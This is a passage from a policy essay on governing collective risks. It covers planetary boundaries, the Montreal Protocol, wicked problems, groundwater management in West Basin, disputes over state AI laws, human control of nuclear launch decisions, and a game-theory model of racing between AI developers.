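Rockström's group judged in 2009 that humanity had crossed three of the boundaries. Updates raised the number to four in 2015 and six in 2023. The latest assessment, in September 2025, added ocean acidification, for a total of seven. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their boundaries globally. Part of the increase comes from new measurements, because the early papers set no numerical boundary for some processes. Critics doubt that land use or fresh water has a global threshold, because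 most of the damage from draining a river happens near the river. For those processes the boundary is largely a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

A finance minister can't tell from a global limit what their own country should do, so researchers have divided the limits among countries. Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands were among the first to have such calculations made. How to divide the limits is not a scientific question. For example, a world with a limit of 50 units of pollution might have two countries, a rich one with 20 million people that emits 60 units and a poor one with 80 million people that emits 40. Equal shares per person would allow the rich country 10 units and the poor one 40. If both instead cut by the same percentage, the rich country would keep 30 units and the poor one 20. Counting past emissions would shrink the rich country's share further, and counting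 the emissions from making the goods it imports would raise its present total.

In 2018, Daniel O'Neill and colleagues compared about 150 countries against global limits on resource use, divided equally per person. No country met its people's basic needs at a level of resource use that would be sustainable for everyone in the world. The comparison is useful as a diagnosis, but no government has to accept the share the study assigned to its country.

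Company targets are easier to act on, because a board can adopt one by itself. The Science Based Targets initiative checks companies' climate plans, and under its most common method each company cuts its own emissions by about 4.2 percent of the starting level every year. This is the equal-percentage rule again, which favours the companies that polluted most at the start. In 2024 the luxury group Kering, the drug maker GSK and the cement maker Holcim became the first to adopt comparable targets for nature, covering matters such as fresh water. Such targets have a named decision-maker and an indicator, but companies can easily abandon them. In 2024 the initiative also removed commitments by more than 200 companies that had failed to submit climate targets in time.

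### Polycrisis

Some researchers think the main danger lies in how crises interact, which even a set of nine separate boundaries doesn't capture. They use the term "polycrisis" for several crises that make one another worse. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, gas became more expensive, which raised the price of fertiliser and food. Poor countries then had to pay more for imports just as rising interest rates made their pandemic debts harder to repay.

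Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues in Canada offer decision-makers a way to map such links. They separate slow stresses, such as debt, from the sudden events that trigger a crisis, and look for places where one measure would relieve several stresses. The historian Niall Ferguson dismissed the idea as "just history happening". The economics writer Noah Smith objected that many mechanisms also dampen shocks, as when a recession lowers energy prices. Both criticisms have some force, but the practical weakness is that no single ministry is responsible for a map that covers everything. The map helps most when it leads to a specific task, such as adding food prices to a central bank's stress test of the country's foreign debt.

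### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described a danger from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone in a cycle:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

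The chlorine is free again at the end, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but other uses grew and world production was rising again by the mid-1980s. In 1985 three British scientists reported that the springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted. Scientists had still not proved that CFCs caused this ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The governments nevertheless agreed that industrial countries would halve their CFC use by about the end of the century.

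Protecting the ozone layer was much cheaper than ending growth. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth trillions, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, and that the United States would have gained even by acting alone. Governments also had few CFC producers to deal with, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more. It later resumed the work, and in 1986 it backed international limits. Substitutes were already available for spray cans, but the treaty helped to create them for many other uses by guaranteeing a market.

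The negotiators also dealt with countries that might stay out. Members had to stop trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with non-members. Once most large markets had joined, a country outside the treaty lost more than it gained. The trade restriction works in a similar way to the bank buffer that follows the borrower across borders. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

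Members could vote to tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list, and the result bound every member without a new round of ratification. They soon used this power, agreeing in 1990 to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000 and in 1992 moving the date to 1996. Governments could therefore start with a modest cut and correct it as the science improved, as Collingridge recommended for early decisions.

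The treaty has had problems with evasion and side effects. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down. Some substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so members agreed in 2016 to phase those down too. Even so, the treaty has eliminated about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

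### Whether ozone was a structural risk

One could object that ozone depletion is the wrong comparison because it was a pollution problem, not a structural risk. Scientists could name the chemicals, regulators could find the factories, and nobody had to change how the economy worked or give up their refrigerator.

Ozone depletion does qualify as a structural risk, though, by the test Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed. If DuPont alone had stopped selling CFCs in 1975, its competitors would probably have supplied most of its customers, and the risk would have stayed about the same. The partial bans of the 1970s failed to stop world production from growing for much the same reason. DuPont was also responding sensibly to its market when it dropped its research on substitutes. Clarke and Whittlestone's view fits the case best. Ozone depletion was a pollution problem with a structural side, and the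 treaty succeeded because it changed the incentives as well as restricting CFCs.

That makes ozone a counterexample to the claim that nobody can act on structural risks, but it was an easy case. Climate change poses the same kind of structural problem, with far more emitters and much costlier substitutes. Advanced AI resembles the ozone case in that only a handful of companies train the most capable models. But nobody yet sells a substitute that would give their customers the same abilities without the risks.

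## Problems with no final solution and no single authority: groundwater, climate and AI rules

Members of the Montreal Protocol can list the chemicals they want to eliminate and measure how much of each is left. Most social problems have no such endpoint. The design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber called them wicked problems, meaning problems with no agreed definition, no final solution and no harmless way to experiment. Most structural risks from AI fit that description, but work on them can still be worthwhile.

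### What makes a problem wicked

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, contrasted wicked problems with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves. Of the ten properties they listed, five matter most for tractability:

- No definitive formulation. Poverty may come from a weak economy, poor schooling or bad health, and whoever settles on one of these causes has also settled on a remedy.
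- No stopping rule. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
- No final test. The effects of a measure keep spreading for years, and late harm may outweigh early benefits.
- No free trials. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then undo it.
- No reliable precedents. A new problem may differ from an old one in a way that matters more than all the similarities, so San Francisco's subway plan may not suit another city.

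These properties make tractability hard to estimate, because nobody can work out what share of a problem a measure solves if the problem has no agreed definition or end. An analyst who defines the danger of AI as mass unemployment would score the same treaty very differently from one who defines it as war between great powers. Progress may still be possible even when it is hard to measure.

### From "wicked" to "intractable"

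Rittel and Webber wrote that although people never solve social problems, they can "re-solve" them over and over, and some answers are better than others. Many medical problems are similar. For example, doctors cannot cure most diabetes, but insulin keeps patients alive for decades.

Rittel and Webber's own examples also count against pessimism. They thought wicked problems included "nearly all public policy issues", and they mentioned adjusting a tax rate and dealing with street crime. Governments adjust tax rates all the time. The rate of violent crime in the United States roughly halved between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s, and far fewer people became victims, even though criminologists still disagree about why. Rittel and Webber would have expected that disagreement, because people can nearly always explain away an awkward result.

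The label "wicked problem" covers both setting a tax rate and gradual disempowerment, so a funder cannot use it to decide which problems to avoid. The policy scholars John Alford and Brian Head argued in 2017 that wickedness comes in degrees. Critics also complain that the label discourages people from working on parts of a problem that they could solve. For example, an AI race between two countries may be wicked, but detecting whether a data centre is training a large model is an engineering problem whose solutions engineers can test.

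Rittel and Webber objected to taming a wicked problem too early, and warned that small improvements can make the larger problem worse. In their example, an office that computerises its paperwork may save money, but it also becomes harder to reorganise, and the people who control the information may resist any change to their role. The example is half a century old, but it describes the adoption of AI rather well. It is a good reason to ask what a partial remedy will make harder to change later, though doing nothing can have the same effect.

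A later paper, *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber’s Dilemmas*, argues that the difficulties come from how institutions are set up, so better administrative methods will not remove them. It recommends involving society in decisions and treating opposition as a chance to learn. That is sensible, but an agency still has to decide whom to invite and what they may change.

### Super wicked problems

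Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, agreed that "wicked" arguably describes most policy problems, and added four features that make some of them, including climate change, "super wicked": time is running out, the people trying to end the problem also cause it, any central authority is weak or missing, and governments put off action even when they know that delay will leave them much worse off.

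Competition to build advanced AI has most of these features, since the leading developers warn about risks they help to create and no world authority can restrain these companies. The time limit is less certain. Climate scientists can estimate how much more carbon can be emitted before the planet warms by a given amount, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AI.

Levin and colleagues compare governments to a smoker who pays someone on Monday to hide the cigarettes on Thursday. They distrust sweeping reforms, which usually fail to pass or cause such a shock that people don't comply. They prefer small measures that gain supporters over time, and they suggest asking three questions about any proposal:

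1. What would make it hard to reverse at once?
2. What would strengthen support among the people it already covers?
3. What would bring in more people?

One of their examples is the American rule that lets young adults stay on a parent's health insurance until they are 26. A committee could add it without a difficult Senate vote, and it immediately gave families a benefit they had reason to defend.

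This advice conflicts less than it seems to with Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct, because Levin and colleagues consider growing support essential but immediate stickiness only useful. For example, a legislature could require AI companies to report serious incidents, with a review of the rule after three years. It could expect insurers and researchers who had come to rely on the reports to defend the rule. But bad rules gain defenders in the same way, so a review should include evidence from people who do not profit from the rule.

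### The pumping race in West Basin

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage without a single authority in charge. Her answer was polycentric governance, in which many partly independent authorities at different scales govern a shared problem. Some of the best evidence for it comes from groundwater management in southern California.

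West Basin is a body of underground water beside the Pacific in Los Angeles County. By 1950 about 250,000 people depended on it. Cities, water companies and industrial firms pumped out more water than rain and rivers put back, so the water level fell and seawater began to seep in. Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, explain that the pumpers kept going because if one of them left water in the ground, another would take it.

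Suppose 100 equal users share a basin, and an extra unit of groundwater saves its user $20 compared with buying water elsewhere but does $50 of damage to the basin. The damage is shared equally, so the user bears 50 cents of it and comes out $19.50 ahead. If all 100 pump an extra unit, each saves $20 but loses $50. California law strengthened the incentive to pump, because years of open pumping could establish a legal right to the water, and a company that cut back might weaken its claim.

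The users and several public bodies got out of this over about twenty years.

1. The water producers formed a voluntary association. Members paid dues and had votes in proportion to the water they pumped, and they used it to share state data and discuss what to do.
2. Some of them went to court in 1945. The case established who was pumping, how much they took and how much the basin could safely supply.
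3. The parties negotiated a cut in pumping, which would bind nobody until 80 percent of them had signed. A user could therefore agree without fear of being the only one to cut back. The final judgment, in 1961, bound everyone in the case, including those who had not signed.
4. A state agency became the "watermaster" and reported each producer's pumping every year. Producers with water rights paid two-thirds of the cost and the state paid the rest.
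5. Voters created a public water district, which imported water to cover the gap between what people used and what they could pump.

Blomquist and Ostrom assessed the programme using data from about 25 years before it began to 30 years after. Pumping had fallen to a level the basin could sustain, and seawater was no longer degrading the basin's water quality further. This was partly because imported water made the pumping limits bearable, though that water came from distant rivers with their own disputes.

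Water users in neighbouring basins learned from one another. Those in Raymond Basin, around Pasadena, had already divided their water through a court. Users in West Basin took 16 years to get from lawsuit to final judgment, whereas those in Central Basin, next door, began in 1962 and finished in 1965. Orange County instead charged users for what they pumped and spent the money on refilling the aquifer.

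### The design principles and their limits

From these and other cases around the world, Ostrom (1990) drew eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tend to share:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for users in changing the rules
- monitoring
- penalties that start small and rise
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- a right to organise that higher authorities respect
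- for larger systems, smaller organisations nested inside bigger ones.

Boundaries and monitoring were very important in West Basin. The court could identify every pumper, and the watermaster could measure what each one took. The 80 percent clause was just as important, although conditional promises are not on the list.

No outside authority imposed the solutions in West Basin, but groundwater users took their first steps "in the shadow of a court order", according to a passage from Ostrom's book quoted in Inkstain's *Losing the groundwater pumping race to the bottom* (2014). Some accounts describe people managing without government, which is less accurate because the basin had many authorities, including a court that could compel the holdouts.

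Success was also fairly rare. California has 430 groundwater basins (Ayres 2016), but only a few groups of users had adopted limits on pumping, despite the long-run gains (Environmental Defense Fund 2018). Those that did usually had more to gain, according to CEnREP's *Collective Management of Groundwater* (2018), for instance because their basin got less rain or its population was growing faster. Weaker local plans met less opposition but did less to stop depletion. In 2014 California stopped relying on voluntary action and required local agencies in the most overused basins to make plans, with the state stepping in if they failed.

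### Ostrom's extension to climate change

Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, applied the argument to greenhouse gases. A city can save on fuel by insulating its buildings and get cleaner air by reducing driving, so it has reasons to act before there is a global treaty. Many separate efforts also allow people to compare results, and may persuade them that others are doing their share. Ostrom still thought a global agreement was necessary, and she recognised the problem of leakage, where strict rules in one place push polluting activity to another.

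The record since then is mixed. World emissions from fossil fuels are higher than in 2010. But German subsidies helped create a mass market for solar panels, Chinese factories expanded to supply it, and the price of panels has fallen by roughly 90%. Even countries with no climate policy now buy them because they are cheap. Polycentric efforts seem to work best when they spread something that benefits whoever adopts it. Restraint is much harder to spread this way, because a country that burns less coal bears the cost but shares the benefit with everyone else.

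AI rules face the same divide. If one state works out a cheap, reliable way to audit a model, others will probably copy it, but if it forbids risky research, a company may do the research elsewhere. This leakage is less of a worry for rules about selling, since a company that wants Californian customers must obey California's consumer laws wherever it is based.

Weak links are the more serious difficulty. A law that makes employers disclose their use of AI in hiring protects the applicants it covers, whatever the neighbouring state does. But if a single careless developer could cause a disaster that crossed borders, people everywhere would be only as safe as the rules in the laxest place where such a developer could work. Monitoring AI is also harder than monitoring groundwater, because nothing measures how dangerous a model is the way a meter measures a well's output.

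### The dispute over state AI laws

American states have started to experiment with AI regulation. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) says California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. One California law, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI*, an explainer from a small news site, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is not much for companies of that size. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on the largest developers.

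The federal government has tried to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states and threatened some of their broadband funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no power to pre-empt them.

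As of 29 November 2026, Congress had passed no statute on the question, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the biggest developers to accept independent audits and report incidents. As introduced in July, it would also stop states from adding their own obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. Democrats take over the House in January, and one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants it to allow stricter state laws and override only weaker ones.

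| Federal choice | Can a state be stricter? | Can a state be laxer? | What developers face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Yes | Yes | As many as 50 sets of rules |
| A minimum standard | Yes | No | One minimum, plus stricter state rules |
| A uniform standard | No | No | One set of rules |

There is a reasonable case for a uniform national standard, because fifty sets of state rules are expensive to follow, particularly for small companies, and a big state can in effect make policy for people who can't vote there. But adopting one now would end most of the states' experiments before anyone knew which rules worked. A minimum standard would raise the weakest state rules and let the experiments continue, but somebody would have to decide which laws count as stricter. For example, one state might require reports within a day but only for deaths, while another might require them within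 a month but for every serious fault.

Other states may learn little from one state's experiment with AI rules, as Colorado shows. In 2024 it passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, which would have made companies manage the risk of discrimination. Industry objected, the state delayed the law, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, with the Justice Department joining in. In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when AI helps decide about a job or a loan, and offer human review where "commercially reasonable". The change may have been a sensible correction or a surrender to pressure, but the original law never took effect, so other states cannot learn from its results.

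### Getting a decision out of each idea

Calling this dispute wicked explains part of it, since people who see a patchwork of rules as the problem want uniformity, while people who see reckless developers as the problem want stricter state rules. But the label alone doesn't provide a proposal Congress could vote on. Rittel and Webber's warning about one-shot decisions is more useful because it suggests putting an end date on whatever Congress passes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that would have done something like this by limiting pre-emption to three years. Three years is a long time in AI, though, and states would need to keep collecting evidence during that period to have a basis for acting afterwards.

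The questions from Levin and colleagues are most helpful to someone already drafting a law. They help the drafter consider who will defend it after the next election, and Colorado's 2024 law apparently lacked such defenders. The questions don't help with choosing the goal, and a company that wants to entrench a weak rule can use them just as well.

Polycentric governance can work when a particular authority can reach the people causing the harm, measure what they do and pass on what it learns. Observing that many bodies have some influence over AI only restates the difficulty. State legislatures could adapt West Basin's 80 percent clause by each passing the same safety duty, to take effect only when states with, say, half the country's population had passed it too. No state would then have to fear driving companies away by acting alone. States already use this device in the National Popular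 Vote compact, which will change how its members choose presidential electors only once they hold a majority of the electoral votes. That compact has been pending since 2007, and a uniform federal standard could block an AI version before it took effect.

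## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions

In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed on one limit to AI when both affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No court or pact binds the nuclear-armed states. Researchers had mostly worried instead about AI that makes nuclear forces easier to find.

### How better tracking makes a war more likely

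Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to hit back after an attack, known as a second strike. States protect that ability mainly by hiding weapons on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. Satellites have photographed the trucks' bases for decades, but human analysts can't study every image in time to follow a vehicle. AI can search images, radar and radio signals continuously.

Suppose a state has 20 missile trucks, and its rival destroys every truck it finds. If finding one truck doesn't change the rival's chance of finding any other, the results are as follows.

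| Chance of finding each truck | Trucks that survive, on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | About 1 in a million |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Improvements in tracking make almost no difference at first but a large difference later. Assuming that each truck is found or missed independently probably overstates the owner's safety, because the same software may do all the searching and so find or miss many trucks together. In the extreme case, where the rival finds either all of them or none, a 95 percent chance of finding each truck means a 95 percent chance that none survives. The rival would also run a 5 percent risk of facing all 20, which might deter it, but the owner may plan for the worst.

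It could build more trucks. With 40, the 36 percent in the table falls to 13 percent, but the rival would see the build-up and may respond. It could also plan to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that a war that began this way might not directly involve any AI systems. Missile defences add to the fear, because the few surviving missiles would also have to get past them.

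The third option is to automate. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. Officers have to detect it, rule out an error and brief the leader, who may have only minutes to decide. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders first. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

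Nobody has shown that AI will make second strikes unreliable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left the question open in 2019. Submarines are still very hard to find because light and radar barely penetrate seawater, and software cannot analyse signals that sensors don't pick up. AI may also help the defender. For a Nuclear Threat Initiative study, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. The interviews pointed to new vulnerabilities and routes to escalation, but also to more reliable warning and stronger deterrence.

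### The wording, from 2022 to Shenzhen

In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France made the first joint promise to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. They made it in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Informing" is a broad word that could cover early warning and intelligence as well as the launch order.

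Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. Neither summary is a treaty, and affirming a need is weaker than promising to do something. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes too far in describing the statement as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to start a launch.

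A month later, the US Congress put the idea into section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025. The section is a statement of policy for the armed forces, so it sets no penalty. Two Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, had proposed a stricter law in 2023 that would have denied federal money to any nuclear launch by AI without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it.

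In September 2026 Lieu and Markey asked President Trump to get Xi to commit to human control of nuclear launch decisions, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). They evidently did not think the Lima sentence was enough. Xi visited Washington the following week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but nothing on AI and nuclear launch.

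Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's version is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, with no mention of military decisions or nuclear weapons.

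| Date | Who | What they said | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control of actions that inform or execute nuclear decisions | None, a conference paper |
| November 2024 | United States, China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None, summaries of a meeting |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards or the human role in launch decisions | A statement of policy in a statute |
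| November 2026 | United States and China, according to Bessent | Human involvement in major military actions | None, one official's account |

The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more than the Lima one if both governments meant what Bessent described. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", and nobody has defined a "major" action. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

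### How the launch pledge does on the six criteria

The launch pledge does very well on the first two criteria for a lever. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and in each one a leader or a small group can decide who may order a launch. That decision can also be stated in one sentence.

The United States gives up little by pledging to keep humans in charge, because it has submarines that would survive an attack and no wish to let software start a war. Leaders also have a personal reason to keep the authority. A state with a small force that is easy to find may think it would give up more. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not specify that a machine would give the order, but a government that fears losing its command system might want one to. The states under the strongest structural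 pressure would therefore give up the most by making the pledge, and the Lima pledge included neither North Korea nor Russia.

A commitment to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions would be hard to verify. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could visit bases and count warheads. That treaty expired in February 2026. But satellites cannot show whether a launch order needs a person's approval, and no government will let a rival read the software that controls its missiles. Officers from rival countries could show each other their procedures, but they could change them the next day.

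This also makes the pledge very easy to reverse. A leader who regretted it could drop it in secret, so the pledge does little to reassure a nervous rival.

A government could also formally keep the pledge while leaving humans very little part in the decision. In 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. He could reject the warning because he had his own reason to doubt it. An officer who had three minutes and saw only a single recommendation combining all the sensor data would have much less basis for doubt, but would still count as a human in control.

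### Detection, targeting and advice

The US military already uses AI in the work that leads up to a launch decision, without breaking the Lima sentence. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to Nobel laureates, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes two commanders of US nuclear forces. One said in October 2024, a month before Lima, that advanced AI gives "decision advantage" and improves deterrence. In March 2026 the other called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse vast streams of data.

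Kimball worries that faster operations will weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. He adds that some advocates of automation want it to help commanders, up to and including the president, make nuclear decisions.

Keeping humans in charge of launch decisions does not remove the original pressure to fire early. If AI finds 19 of the 20 missile trucks, their owner has the same reason to fire early whether a person or a program gives the order. A leader under that pressure might well start a war even with humans in full control of the launch decision.

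Extending the pledge to detection would be much harder, and a complete ban would probably be a mistake. The same software that finds a rival's trucks may also recognise a false alarm, and a government that gave it up would lose both abilities. A narrower rule could cover only attack warnings. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, typically satellites and radar, before treating an attack as real. The United States and China could each promise never to treat an AI system's warning as confirmed until a separate sensor had also detected the attack and a separate team had agreed. The promise would be no easier to verify, but it would preserve the chance for someone to doubt a warning, as Petrov did.

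The threat to hidden weapons needs a different remedy. One precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States left in 2002. The treaty limited a technology that could have undermined the second strike. Each side could check the other's compliance from space because missile defences needed large radars that took years to build. But AI tracking runs on ordinary computers and uses satellites that also monitor crops and shipping, so inspectors would have trouble deciding what to count.

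### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have found it much harder to agree on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They have discussed these weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, its 128 parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument". Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

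Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But every decision needed consensus, and the United States and Russia were reluctant to accept limits.

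The consensus rule explains some of the difference from the launch pledge, since any of the 128 states could block a text, while the Lima pledge needed only two to agree. But the rule cannot be the main reason, because a meeting between Washington and Moscow alone would have run into the same reluctance. Verification cannot be the main reason either, because it is about equally weak in both cases. For example, a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

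The military disadvantage of restraint is a better explanation. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is more likely to hit. An army that gives up such drones loses battles it might have won, whereas hardly any general wants automatic nuclear launch. Limits on autonomous weapons are also harder to define. Everybody can recognise a nuclear launch, but many warships have for decades carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the next two years should be used to work out which weapons to forbid and which to regulate.

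The contrast is partly unfair, because Lima produced one non-binding sentence, while most countries in Geneva wanted a treaty. The parties in Geneva could also agree when they settled for a general statement. In 2019 they had already endorsed a non-binding principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

### A symbol or a floor

Some see the launch pledge as symbolic because governments promised not to do something they didn't want to do. AI Frontiers argues that AI will not end up deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, because that will always be a decision of politics and war. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), which introduces a University of Pennsylvania project, says that governments have found an AI launch relatively easy to disavow but still have not formally committed to renouncing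 it.

"Always" is too strong, given how close Perimeter came to automating launch decisions. A promise that is easy to make today may also restrain a more frightened government later, particularly if its officers have trained for years to expect a human decision.

Others see the pledge as a minimum that later agreements can build on. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) presented it that way at the time. Perry World House thinks AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to agree on together than separately, because concern about AI has created momentum that ordinary arms control has lost. It also argues that agreements could last even though AI changes fast, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, which would give the rules years to take effect. Because much of the technology is commercial, some testing standards are already public, and a treaty could refer to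 them without exposing secret programmes.

So far the floor has held up rather poorly. The leaders' later statements replaced Lima's precise wording with vaguer language, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The dialogue and the incident channel from September 2026 are real additions, and the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but these could have happened without Lima.

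The history of arms control is a reason for patience and some caution. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but they kept testing underground. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has never entered into force. The 1963 ban was still worth having because it ended most of the radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race.

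The launch pledge has no comparable benefit yet, because no state is known to have been about to hand the launch decision to AI. Its value depends mostly on what governments add to it. The crisis memorandum is the most promising place to start, since both militaries have already agreed to write it and could include the rule on confirming warnings. Trump and Xi also plan to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least sign a joint text that includes the Lima sentence.

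## Slowing the race between AI developers

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants software to start a nuclear war, so they gave up little by saying so. But AI developers would have to give up something they want in order to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook two-player collective-action problem.

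### The race as a game

Suppose developers A and B each choose to race or to pace their work, which means going slowly enough for safety research to keep up. The payoffs below are illustrative and combine each company's profit with its own fear of a disaster. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B paces, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by pacing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by pacing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both paced.

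An expected fine above 2 makes pacing the better choice, because racing is worth 2 more than pacing whatever the rival does. If a regulator fines racers 5 but catches only 30 percent of them, the expected fine is 1.5 and both companies still race. If better inspection raises the share caught to 60 percent, the expected fine is 3 and both companies pace, even though the fine is still 5.

A conditional promise can work without a regulator. Each company promises to pace for as long as the other does, and to race again once it catches the other cheating. A cheater gets 8 until its rival finds out and 3 afterwards. If the rival finds out after a share *d* of the period, the cheater averages 8*d* + 3(1 − *d*), or 3 + 5*d*. That is less than the 6 it would get if both kept pacing whenever *d* is below 0.6, so in a ten-month agreement a company gains nothing by cheating if its rival notices within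 six months.

The promise has two weaknesses. If both companies are already racing, neither gains by slowing down first. The promise also works only if the cheated company can get back into an even race. If a few months' head start in automating AI research gave a permanent lead, the cheater would keep the 8.

The payoffs are also open to dispute. A developer frightened enough of its own models might value racing alone at 5 instead of 8, and would then prefer to pace as long as its rival did. Executives who call for a joint slowdown are in effect claiming to have these preferences, and if they mean it, they mainly need to be able to believe each other.

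### The Charter and the safety frameworks

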